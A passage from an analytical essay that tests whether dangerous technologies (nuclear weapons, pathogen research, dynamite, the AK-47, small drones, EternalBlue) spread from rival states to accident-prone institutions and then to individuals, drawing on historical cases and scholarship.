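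Hymans blames poor management. The successful early projects left technical decisions to scientists and engineers, while in many later ones, rulers interfered constantly and rewarded loyalty over competence. Money didn't make up for poor management. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium, and on average the countries that failed were richer per person than those that succeeded. China, which built a bomb in nine years, also fits this explanation, because the general who ran its project protected his experts from Mao's politics.

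Seventeen cases is a small sample, and bad management was only one obstacle to the later projects. Foreign governments also bombed facilities and restricted exports. Still, export controls and inspections were weak until the early 1990s, well after the slowdown began. Weak demand probably explains most of the restraint among rich countries, and poor management explains much of the failure among countries that tried. Hymans reasons that if governments with a billion dollars struggle to make fissile material, claims that a terrorist group could easily build a bomb deserve scepticism.

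The restraint may be weakening. The treaty's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). In February, Poland's president called for his country to pursue its own nuclear capabilities (Rao, *Nuclear proliferation gathers pace globally*, 2026). By November, members of Iran's parliament were debating withdrawal from the treaty (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). These are still decisions by states, so none would take the bomb beyond the first stage of the sequence.

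### Accidents came early

Nuclear accidents began when only one state had the bomb, although the sequence puts accidents second. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, received fatal doses of radiation in separate laboratory accidents in August 1945 and May 1946, more than three years before the first Soviet test.

Castle Bravo, the 1954 test that far exceeded its predicted yield, was part of the arms race. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and the Americans wanted a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry. Fallout forced people on Rongelap and other atolls from their homes, and a crewman of a Japanese fishing boat caught in the fallout died later that year. In the autumn of 1957, serious accidents occurred at a Soviet plutonium complex in the Urals and at Windscale in England, where reactors were making material for British bombs.

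Errors in the warning systems could have done far more harm. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live computers of the American air defence command, which showed a large Soviet missile attack. A faulty computer chip produced another false alarm the following June. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported several American missiles on their way, apparently because of sunlight reflected from clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. These errors were dangerous because each side kept missiles ready to launch and feared that the other would strike first, so the accident risk came largely from the rivalry.

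Nuclear power fits the sequence better. Reactors spread from a few weapons programmes to utilities in about thirty countries, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima followed. But the danger of accidents overlapped with the danger of nuclear war, because Chernobyl exploded in 1986, the year the world's nuclear arsenals peaked. Whether the nuclear case supports the middle stage depends partly on whether "the technology" means the bomb or nuclear fission in general.

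In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan debated the effects of more states acquiring nuclear weapons. Waltz held that the weapons make governments cautious, because even a small force that can survive an attack could retaliate with unacceptable damage. Their gradual spread might therefore make war less likely. Sagan replied that the organizations that control the weapons follow routines, hide mistakes and pursue their own interests. Officers might favour preventive war or neglect to protect their forces, and complicated systems would sometimes fail in unforeseen ways.

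Much of Sagan's evidence came from the United States, the richest and most experienced nuclear power. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he describes a night during the Cuban missile crisis when a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, climbing the fence. The guard's alarm set off others in the region. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, which sent pilots running to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. Sagan argues that if this could happen in the United States, a poorer country with less experience would have little reason to expect better.

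India and Pakistan offer some support for both Waltz and Sagan. The two countries fought a limited war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. The weapons had not made them too cautious to fight, but neither country used them. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile without a warhead into Pakistan, which did not retaliate. Waltz could cite the restraint as evidence for his view, and Sagan could cite the accidental launch.

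Accident risk, however, depends on how many weapons there are and how their owners keep them, so counting states is probably the wrong way to estimate it. Kristensen and colleagues believe that India and Pakistan store nearly all their warheads separately from their missiles, while the United States, Russia, Britain and France together have about 2,100 ready for use at short notice. A country with 60 warheads in a depot may add less risk than an established power does by putting another hundred on alert. By this measure, the risk was probably highest during the arms race, when there were fewer nuclear states than today but several times as many weapons.

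### Smugglers and thieves

Nuclear technology has partly spread below the state level, mainly through sellers. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch company involved in uranium enrichment and took centrifuge designs home. He later led Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s, he and a network of businessmen and engineers in several countries sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Investigators exposed the network in 2003, after officials intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the next year.

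Libya bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design from Khan's network, but it gave up its programme without having produced a bomb or the material for one. Its experience suggests that George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, was wrong when he claimed that anyone with a hundred million dollars could now become a nuclear power. The network's known customers were all governments. Potter writes that private actors might be suppliers, middlemen or end-users, and the Khan case is firm evidence only for the first two.

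Theft comes closer to getting a group past the hardest step, since stolen material would let it skip the enrichment plant. In 1992 an employee of a research institute near Moscow took about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. In 1994 police in Prague seized about 2.7 kilograms. These are small fractions of what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes a bomb would need, and no confirmed theft has given a private group enough for one. Several of the best-known cases followed the Soviet collapse, when guards and scientists went unpaid and records were poor. A state that already had the bomb had lost control of its stores, but the technology had not become any easier.

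Iran's government holds the most worrying stock of highly enriched uranium today. It shut inspectors out after American and Israeli strikes in June 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still could not verify the location of 440.9 kilograms of the material, though that does not mean anyone has stolen it. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran in February 2026, which President Donald Trump has said was meant to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. The prospect of another nuclear state contributed to a war between states, a structural danger that the sequence places at the beginning.

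### Which reading survives?

The history of nuclear weapons contradicts the idea that each new danger replaces the one before it. The rivalry between the United States and Russia continued after seven other countries acquired the bomb, and several of those countries now have arms races of their own. The history also does not fit strict addition, in which each danger joins the earlier ones in order. Accidents happened both before and during the arms race, and the third danger, an individual or small group using a nuclear weapon, has not occurred.

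The idea that the relative weights of the risks shifted fits better, though the spread of the technology explains little of that shift. The end of the Cold War lowered the danger of a superpower war. Fear of nuclear terrorism became much more prominent after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which involved no nuclear technology and revealed something about al-Qaeda's motives but not its access to uranium. The sequence matches the order in which governments came to fear these dangers more closely than the order in which events happened.

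Measured by expected deaths, terrorists have also very probably never posed a greater nuclear risk than states. Suppose a general nuclear war would kill 100 million people and a terrorist bomb 100,000. If the chance of war were 0.1 per cent a year, terrorists would have to set off a bomb every year to cause the same expected number of deaths. Obama may still have been right in Prague that the risk of a nuclear attack had gone up, if he meant the chance that someone would explode a single weapon.

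## Did biological weapons and pathogen research follow the sequence?

Work on dangerous microbes began outside government, unlike work on nuclear weapons. In 1876 Robert Koch, a German country doctor with a laboratory in his home, showed that a particular bacterium causes anthrax. About forty years later, during the First World War, German agents used the same bacterium to infect draft animals bound for the Allied armies. Doctors, hospitals and universities therefore had the organism decades before any army tried to use it as a weapon, so this history departs from the start of the three-stage sequence, which begins with a few powerful states.

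However, growing a microbe is much easier than deliberately infecting thousands of people with it, which only states have done so far. Whether biological weapons and pathogen research followed the sequence depends partly on which of these two abilities counts as the technology, just as the answer for nuclear technology depends partly on whether it means fission or the bomb.

### State programmes and the treaty against them

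In *Biosecurity Reconsidered*, Koblentz (2010) counts only two confirmed modern cases of one state attacking another with disease: the German sabotage campaign and Japan's repeated attacks on soldiers and civilians in China between 1939 and 1942. Since then, states have used biological agents against people who could not retaliate in kind. Rhodesia used them against rebels in the late 1970s, and South Africa used them against rebels and anti-apartheid activists in the 1980s. In 1978 Bulgaria, with Soviet help, attacked two dissidents in the West with the poison ricin. All of this is misuse in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, and the Japanese attacks are probably the deadliest deliberate use of disease in modern times. States misused biology earlier and more than individuals did, although the sequence associates misuse with individuals.

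Rivalry between states also drove the early programmes. Britain, Canada and the United States built theirs during the Second World War, largely because they feared a German one that turned out to be tiny. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. It could do so because it had nuclear weapons, and many officials doubted that germs, which act slowly and depend on the weather, would be much use in battle. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the administration, also argued that biological weapons might give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten mass death, and that American work on them would encourage those countries to develop them. So a leading power left the competition partly because it expected the weapon to spread, and the sequence does not account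 for governments that anticipate its later stages in this way.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids all members, including those that already had biological weapons, to develop, produce or stockpile them, but it has no system of inspections. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) argues that agreement was relatively easy because some powerful countries thought they had more effective weapons available, which also made them care less about checking that everyone complied.

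The Soviet Union joined the convention but violated it, keeping large stocks of biological agents, enormous production plants and a network of laboratories working on genetically engineered agents. The programme employed tens of thousands of scientists in the late 1970s, according to *The reemergent 1977 H1N1 strain and the gain-of-function debate* (Rozo and Gronvall, 2015). Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the programme who later emigrated to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed that the United States had really renounced biological weapons. Without inspections, the Americans had no good way to convince them. This was still a structural risk, though an unusual one, because only the Soviet side was racing to build weapons.

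The Soviet programme was not the last. Iraq deployed missile warheads and bombs containing biological agents during the 1991 Gulf War. In 2005 the US State Department suspected six countries of violating the convention: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. In 2021 it assessed that North Korea and Russia had active offensive programmes, though Russia denies having one. Trager still thinks the convention has probably reduced the influence of biological weapons on world affairs, because scientists cannot admit to working on them and almost no government claims to have them.

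### The accident record

Laboratory accidents predate all of these programmes. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 led to cases in the community and 29 caused deaths. Because the list includes only leaks that were noticed and reported, and gives no count of laboratories, it can't show whether accidents at a typical site have become more or less common.

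Koblentz argues that state weapons programmes historically posed the greatest risk of accidents, because they grew pathogens in large quantities, worked with airborne particles and tested weapons outdoors. In 1971 a Soviet field test of the smallpox virus on an island in the Aral Sea caused a small outbreak. In April 1979 a Soviet biological weapons facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people.

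However, only one of the seven outbreaks that Dhawan and colleagues examine closely came from a weapons programme. The others involved vaccine production, diagnostic work or ordinary research. In 1955 an American company, Cutter Laboratories, sold batches of polio vaccine that still contained live virus, which left 164 people severely paralysed and killed 10. In 2019 a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and let bacteria escape in its waste gas. By the end of November 2020 the city had reported 10,528 cases of brucellosis, a disease people usually catch from livestock, and no deaths.

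The influenza epidemic of 1977, which may have been an accident, spread much further. H1N1 influenza had disappeared from people in 1957. It reappeared in north-east China in May 1977, spread through the Soviet Union and then went round the world. Most of those who fell ill were under about 21 and had never been exposed to it. Its genes were almost identical to those of strains from around 1950, although a virus passing between hosts for 27 years should have changed a good deal. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* infers that someone had kept it in storage, and gives a laboratory accident or a live-vaccine trial as the most likely origin.

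Two clues point towards vaccine work. Many, but not all, samples of the virus were sensitive to temperature, as is typical of weakened strains used in live vaccines. The timing also fits, because a 1976 outbreak at Fort Dix, an American army base, had revived interest in influenza vaccines. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting that April heard that several investigators outside Western Europe planned to develop and test live vaccines from the Fort Dix strain, and they urged extreme caution.

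Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that there had been a leak. The WHO ruled one out in January 1978 and suggested in 1979 that the virus might have come from chickens, as Pielke recounts in *The Original Pandemic Lab Leak Debate*. Dhawan and colleagues treat a laboratory origin as established. They write that Western scientists avoided discussing it because they wanted to keep working with their Chinese and Soviet counterparts, and that the idea became widely accepted only in 2009 and 2010. Rozo and Gronvall more cautiously conclude that the epidemic was probably not natural, and they consider several explanations, including a deliberate release. A deliberate release seems the least likely, since the virus spread early among the Soviet Union's own people and most older adults could resist it.

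A laboratory escape and a careless vaccine trial would have much the same implications for the sequence. Either would be a medical research accident that had worldwide effects and happened while the Soviet weapons programme was still expanding. It would also count against Koblentz's view that weapons programmes posed the greatest accident risk, because none of their known accidents spread so widely.

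Janet Parker, the last person known to have died of smallpox, probably caught it at the University of Birmingham in England, where she worked as a medical photographer on the floor above a smallpox research laboratory. She fell ill in August 1978, ten months after the last natural case, in Somalia, and died on 11 September. Her mother caught the disease but survived. Government investigators thought the virus had most likely travelled through a service duct, but a court cleared the university in 1979, and the route remains uncertain.

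The best evidence for the middle stage comes from SARS, a severe respiratory disease. No laboratory had the virus before the outbreak of 2002–03. After scientists identified it, institutes in several countries began to study it, and within about a year six people at three of these institutes had separately caught it.

- **Singapore, August 2003:** a graduate student was working on West Nile virus in samples that also contained the SARS virus. He infected nobody else.
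- **Taiwan, December 2003:** a scientist at a military research institute cleaned up a leaking waste bag without proper protection, because he was in a hurry to travel. He then flew to a conference in Singapore.
- **Beijing, early 2004:** four researchers at the National Institute of Virology caught the virus. One was a student who did not work with it at all. Her mother died after caring for her, and a nurse who caught the disease from her passed it to five more people.

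Officials at first omitted two of the Beijing infections from their account. In these cases diffusion came before the accidents, as the sequence predicts. But the first to hold the virus were ordinary research institutes, and no arms race had come before.

The origin of COVID-19 is unsettled. Dhawan and colleagues report that a WHO advisory group found spread from animals to be the best-supported explanation, but could not exclude a laboratory accident because it had not received all the information it requested. The dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, concerns both accidents and misuse. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* describes how influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in early 2012, after two laboratories made H5N1 bird flu more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted more than eight months.

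### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and postal inspectors spent seven years on the case and examined more than 1,000 possible suspects. They focused on a former Army researcher, Steven Hatfill, but later cleared him. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) names Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, as the sole culprit. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

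Part of that evidence was genetic. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which the Army institute had held since 1981 and shared with other laboratories. Investigators concluded that the spores in the letters descended from a single flask that Ivins had created and maintained. They then used interviews, alibis and laboratory records to rule out the other people with access to it, and pointed to the hours Ivins had spent in the laboratory just before each mailing. They believed his motive was fear that the anthrax vaccine research he had spent much of his career on would fail.

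The FBI asked the National Research Council to review the science behind its investigation. The Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask as the source of the spores but did not prove it. Some of the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the investigators had not explored rigorously. The flask was also not the immediate source, because someone would have had to grow new spores from its contents. The Council concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not review the rest of the criminal case and took no view on who was guilty.

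The Council also doubted that anyone could tell how skilled the sender was. Preparing the spores might have taken two or three days or several months, depending on the method, which is unknown. Koblentz had argued a year earlier that if Ivins was responsible, he had a combination of skill, experience and equipment that only people connected with a state programme have. Ivins did have these advantages, but on the Council's account nobody can tell from the spores whether the sender needed all of them.

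If the Justice Department is right, the attack was both misuse by an individual and a leak from a state programme. One man acted for his own reasons, and a change in his motives or his access would have prevented the deaths. But a government had supplied the strain, the laboratory and the vaccination that protected him. As with the employee who carried uranium out of a research institute near Moscow in 1992, an insider exploited what the state already had, and the capability became no easier for outsiders to acquire. The letters would support the last stage of the sequence only if the sender had worked without an institution, which nobody has shown.

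Biological weapons and pathogen research reveal a gap in the sequence, which treats institutions and individuals as separate holders. Every institution that takes up dangerous work also gives some of its staff the means to misuse it. Koblentz reports that by 2009 more than 14,000 people worked in over 1,300 high-containment laboratories in the United States, with access to many of the resources that Ivins had. The risk of misuse can therefore grow along with the risk of accidents during the middle stage, before any amateur has the skills to do this work.

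### Can outsiders acquire the skill?

Those who argue that biology is spreading further point first to falling costs. The first human genome took 13 years and about $3 billion to sequence. According to Koblentz, a company sequenced James Watson's genome in 2007 in two months for about $200,000, and the price is now a few hundred dollars. Scientists have also learned to make DNA to order, and in 2002 a team announced that it had built a poliovirus from scratch. Amateur biologists now work outside institutions. Bostrom worries that synthetic biology could suddenly let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies should provide DNA synthesis as a service, instead of people buying their own machines, so that many people could still obtain DNA but few could make it unobserved.

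The record of outsiders is much less alarming than these trends. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made about 750 people ill. Koblentz finds no other group that had caused casualties with a biological agent before the anthrax letters. Aum Shinrikyo had money and wanted to commit mass killing, but its efforts to produce deadly pathogens and toxins harmed nobody. American intelligence officials believed that 15 terrorist groups had shown an interest in biological weapons, but that only three were committed to causing mass casualties with them. In 2008 a US government commission judged that a biological terrorist attack was more likely than not within five years, but no mass-casualty attack followed.

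Several researchers explain this record by the need for tacit knowledge. Kathleen Vogel, whose work Koblentz summarizes, argues that equipment and scientific papers are not enough without laboratory skills, practical experience and a team that combines several specialities. People develop these mostly inside established scientific communities, and the internet is a poor substitute. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar conclusion by studying past weapons programmes and interviewing people who had worked in them. Soviet managers needed years to reproduce an existing anthrax weapon at a new plant in Kazakhstan, even though they could send documents and experienced staff. She also found that secrecy and bad management made it harder for scientists to learn from one another, much as Hymans found in failed nuclear projects.

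In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity: Challenging the "Myths"* (2014), Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris disputed the idea that synthetic biology was removing the need for skill. Automation may replace one kind of expertise while leaving others just as necessary, and access to cheap DNA does not give someone a working pathogen. They also questioned the common assumption that terrorists want sophisticated biological weapons. Koblentz questioned it too. He knew of no terrorist group that had tried to genetically engineer a pathogen, and ordinary anthrax sent by post had already caused enormous alarm.

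This is good evidence about the past, and it fits Sandberg and Nelson's result that the hardest step does most to limit who can succeed, but it is weaker evidence about the future. Tacit knowledge can become less important if companies sell the difficult work as a service or machines do it. Researchers have also run a randomized trial of whether AI helps laboratory novices. And the need for tacit knowledge doesn't stop people like Ivins, who already have the skill.

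Voicing fear that outsiders could make a weapon can give them the idea. After the invasion of Afghanistan, American forces recovered a memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, complained that his organization had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern that they were simple to produce. In this case, interest in the weapons spread much faster than the ability to produce them.

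### Koblentz's taxonomy

Koblentz sorted biological threats by their source and by whom they mainly endanger. He objected that a common scheme, which placed them on a single line from natural disease through accidents to deliberate attack, hid important differences between the actors. States are the most capable of mass-casualty attacks but have the least interest in them, because they fear retaliation and doubt that the weapons would work as planned. Some terrorists have the interest but have not shown the ability, and ordinary criminals have almost no interest or ability.

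| Source | Mainly endangers states | Mainly endangers individuals and societies |
|---|---|---|
| States | Biological warfare between states | Attacks on rebels and dissidents |
| Non-state actors | Terrorism; research that others could misuse | Biological crimes; laboratory accidents |
| Nature | Pandemics | Epidemic and endemic diseases |

The table isn't chronological, which suits a field where all six boxes have had cases at the same time. In 1978, for example, Bulgaria was attacking dissidents, the Soviet Union was making biological weapons, a university laboratory was the likely source of a smallpox death, and an influenza strain, probably from a laboratory, was circulating worldwide.

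Some cases still fit the taxonomy poorly. It lists laboratory accidents under non-state actors, although Koblentz thinks state weapons programmes posed the greatest risk of such accidents. It also classes Ivins's alleged crime as terrorism by non-state actors, although he was a government employee. Where these cases belong depends on whether one classifies them by the person who acted or by the institution that made the act possible, and the institution matters more for a question about diffusion.

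Koblentz also describes how a response to one threat can increase another. Fear of bioterrorism, concern about new diseases and the commercial promise of biotechnology led to a boom in high-containment laboratories. In 2009 the United States had seven laboratories at the highest safety level and was building seven more. The number of countries that declared biodefence programmes rose from 13 in 1993 to 25 in 2007. More laboratories mean more places where an accident can happen and more insiders. Other states may suspect that defensive work conceals a weapons programme and start or continue one of their own. This runs against the sequence, because the threat of misuse by a few people helped to spread dangerous work to more institutions, which gave rival governments new reasons for suspicion.

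That makes replacement a poor description of biology, and strict addition is no better, because accidents came before the state programmes and a religious group poisoned salad bars while the Soviet programme was still growing. Shifting weights is the most reasonable reading. State biological warfare was probably the largest deliberate danger for much of the twentieth century, and the American renunciation and the convention reduced it unevenly, as the Soviet violation shows. Accidents in civilian laboratories probably matter more than they once did because there are more such laboratories. The evidence for a further shift towards individuals is thin. The deadliest biological attack in the United States that investigators have blamed on one person killed five people, and their suspect had worked with anthrax for more than twenty years.

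## Do other technologies spread in the same order?

Nuclear weapons and biology are only two cases, which is not enough to establish a general sequence, and neither gives much evidence about the last stage, misuse by individuals. Several technologies that could not devastate a civilization did reach small groups and individuals, and their histories can be used to check whether holders and harms appear in the same order.

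### Closed and open innovation

The three-stage sequence assumes that states get a dangerous technology first, which depends largely on who develops it. In *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin distinguishes closed from open innovation. In closed innovation, military or scientific elites restrict access through secret programmes, security clearances and patents. The resulting technologies tend to be expensive, rare and hard to build, like nuclear weapons, battleships and jet fighters. In open innovation, companies spread the technology commercially to reach as many customers as possible, so ordinary people can buy it, alter it and combine it with other things, often without understanding how it works.

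For this reason, Cronin thinks the nuclear age is a poor guide to the present, and prefers to compare the present with the late nineteenth century. Alfred Nobel invented dynamite after experimenting in a shed behind the family home in Stockholm, Guglielmo Marconi built a radio in his attic, and the Wright brothers designed their aeroplane in a home workshop. She puts the cost of each invention at under $1,000. No government programme produced them, though armies came to depend on all three.

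A government can also open up a closed technology. According to Cronin, the United States began to do this deliberately in 1993, when it opened taxpayer-funded information technologies to commercial development around the world. Access widened without rivals having to steal or copy anything.

### Dynamite

Dynamite is the clearest counterexample to the sequence, because it reached violent individuals without a prior arms race between states. Its history began with accidents involving nitroglycerin, which Nobel wanted to sell for construction. He started making it in 1862 at a small plant outside Stockholm. The venture killed his youngest brother, Emil, according to the Science History Institute. The magazine Invention & Technology describes a blast that killed 60 people as workers unloaded a shipment in Panama, and another a few days later that destroyed a Wells Fargo office in San Francisco.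 Railways and steamship lines refused to carry the liquid, and Congress considered making any accident with it a crime.

Nobel stabilized nitroglycerin to make it safer to handle, and patented the result as dynamite in 1867. Because dynamite was much safer to carry, it reduced the risk of accidents for miners and railway builders, but it also made misuse easier for assassins.

Armies had little interest in dynamite at first. In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of Audrey Cronin's book *Power to the People*, Boyd Brown explains that armies wanted long-range artillery and found dynamite too shattering and unstable for that purpose. Revolutionaries only needed a small bomb. In 1881 a Russian group called People's Will used dynamite to assassinate Tsar Alexander II, and over the following decades anarchists and others carried out bombings on every continent except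 Antarctica. Cronin estimates that this wave killed or injured thousands of civilians. At the time, a person in Oregon could buy dynamite for 36 cents a pound.

States eventually gained from Nobel's work, because he also invented ballistite, an explosive that made rapid-fire artillery possible. Cronin argues that the European powers entered the First World War without understanding how such commercial inventions had changed warfare. For high explosives, the order was roughly accidents, then misuse by small groups, then war between states, which is nearly the reverse of the predicted sequence.

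Some evidence suggests that access affected where the attacks happened. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) reports that Cronin studied 1,291 bombings, the vast majority of them within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People* (Stiles, 2023) reports that most of the attacks in Europe were within 200 miles of one. However, explosives factories would tend to be near mines, railways and cities, where angry workers and prominent targets also were, so the distances alone cannot separate the effect of access from that of motive.

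Motives and policing clearly mattered too. Governments were slow to regulate a product that industry depended on, even after a wave of accidents and attacks. Hammes credits regulation with reducing the bombings in Europe, while Stiles emphasizes Cronin's point about cooperation between police and intelligence services. In the United States, which did not regulate dynamite effectively, anarchists and unionists carried out 216 bombings between 1867 and 1934. Hammes writes that the bombings continued until the country dealt with their social causes. If he is right, misuse declined there while dynamite was still easy to get, so the danger that comes with wide access to a technology can decline even if access stays wide.

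The historian Randall Law, who introduces the roundtable, praises the book but objects to its use of a popular model in which modern terrorism starts with the anarchists. The model leaves out what he considers the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century, waged by the Ku Klux Klan, other white supremacists and government officials after the American Civil War. Dynamite gave small groups a more powerful weapon, but they had used terror, including lynching, without it.

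### The AK-47 and small drones

The Soviet army adopted the AK-47 rifle in the late 1940s, and Stalin kept it secret because he thought it gave his soldiers an advantage. The Soviet Union helped to arm North Korea during the Korean War but did not supply this rifle. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, used the rifle to win allies and earn money. Within a few years China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making versions of it, and Yugoslavia worked out how to copy it. Hammes describes how rifles from factories in such countries reached insurgents through legal and illegal markets.

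The rifle's spread fits the movement from states to small groups fairly well, but rivalry between states helped cause it. Moscow armed its friends because it was competing for them. There was also no period in between when research institutions had accidents with the rifle, because its other holders were armies and arms factories.

The rifle's effect on war is hard to measure. Rebels won 34.9 per cent of their wars between 1900 and 1949 and 55 per cent after 1950, according to figures that Law and colleagues quote from Cronin's book. Cronin warns that the rifle is not the only reason. Many of the later wars were against colonial governments that were already losing the will to stay, which would have raised the rebels' success rate whatever weapons they used.

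Large armed drones were expensive, and states had them first, but small drones came from a consumer market. BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups* puts the price of small drones at under $1,000. In October 2016, the Islamic State killed two Kurdish soldiers with a bomb hidden in a drone that they were examining. Rassler's *The Islamic State and Drones* describes a video the group released three months later, which showed modified quadcopters dropping munitions. Hammes writes that the group flew 70 drone missions in one 24-hour period in 2017 and almost stopped Iraqi forces from moving. The threat peaked that spring and then declined along with the rest of the group's power.

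BISI dates the first large-scale military use of commercial drones to the war in Ukraine in 2022. If that is right, an insurgent group used them intensively about five years before regular armies did so on a large scale.

Many other groups have followed. ACLED, which records political violence, counts 469 non-state armed groups that used drones in attacks at least once in the five years to 2025. In Colombia it recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The Colombian defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333 for the same years. The ministry's 2025 count is more than double ACLED's, but both counts rise steeply. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread in Myanmar to commercial parts,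 freely available knowledge and improvised production.

These users are mostly insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels, which have members and money, so they are weaker evidence about people acting alone. In 2011, a Massachusetts man planned to bomb the Pentagon with a remote-controlled aircraft but never carried out the attack.

### EternalBlue and automated flaw-finding tools

A digital weapon can pass from a state to everyone else in a day. EternalBlue was a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft and many others attributed it to the US National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2017 an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published it online. In May someone used it in WannaCry, malicious software that locked people out of their data and demanded a ransom. Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017) reported infections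 in at least 150 countries.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss of the tool to the American military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen" (KNAU, 2017). The comparison understates the danger in that anyone can copy software and use it repeatedly, while a missile can be fired only once. It also overstates the danger, because nobody can disarm stolen missiles from a distance, whereas Microsoft had released a security update on 14 March, before the Shadow Brokers published the tool. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) explains that many computers worldwide, including some in hospitals, still lacked the update when the attack came. The damage therefore depended on how widely the update had been installed as well as on how far the tool had spread.

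EternalBlue skipped the middle stage of the sequence. It may not be a good example of the last stage either, because in December 2017 the American government publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry. Publication gave individuals access to the tool, but if the accusation is correct, another state carried out the best-known attack with it. That would fit Sandberg and Nelson's finding that the most likely attacker is still a powerful one.

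Software for finding such flaws has had a much less alarming history. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that automated tools have for years found flaws on a scale that no human could match. Developers published many of these tools for anyone to use. The tools became a standard part of defence, though attackers could have made great use of them. Defenders had the same tools and better access to the systems they were testing, and organizations that wanted safer software paid for much of the work.

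Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had the advantage for a brief period in the internet's history, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops and search engines. Their argument is strongest for organizations that can act on what the tools find. A software company can fix its own product, but users such as hospitals have to install the fix, and WannaCry showed how many users had not. The essay shows that defenders can benefit from diffusion, but it does not count the attacks that the tools enabled or prevented, so it does not establish how often defenders benefit more than attackers.

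### What separates the cases

| Technology | Where it began | Bottleneck | Who gained access next | First known serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | A private business | Making nitroglycerin safe to handle | Industry and the public, including bombers | Accidents with nitroglycerin, before dynamite existed |
| AK-47 | The Soviet state | Secrecy, then factory production | Allied states, then insurgents | Soviet use against an uprising in Berlin in 1953, by Stiles's account |
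| Small drones | The consumer market | Cheap, easily controlled aircraft | Armed groups, then armies on a large scale | Attacks by armed groups |
| EternalBlue | The NSA, by Microsoft's account | Finding the flaw and building the tool | Anyone online | WannaCry, though secret use may have come earlier |
| Automated flaw-finding tools | Researchers and software developers | Expertise and access to the software under test | Defenders and attackers together | No single clear case |

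The AK-47 and EternalBlue fit the part of the sequence in which a capability spreads from states to smaller groups. In both cases, a government paid to overcome the bottleneck for its own purposes, and outsiders gained access only when it shared the result or lost control of it. Dynamite and small drones do not fit, because civilian customers paid for their development. Once a company has a reason to make something cheap, safe and easy to use, small groups can get it without an army having it first.

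The middle stage fits these cases less well than the other two stages do. Only the history of dynamite includes a clear series of serious accidents, and those happened in private industry at the very beginning. Neither the AK-47 nor EternalBlue needed to pass through ordinary research institutions before it reached people outside the state. Whether a technology has an accident stage probably depends more on how dangerous it is to make, store and move than on how many kinds of institution hold it.

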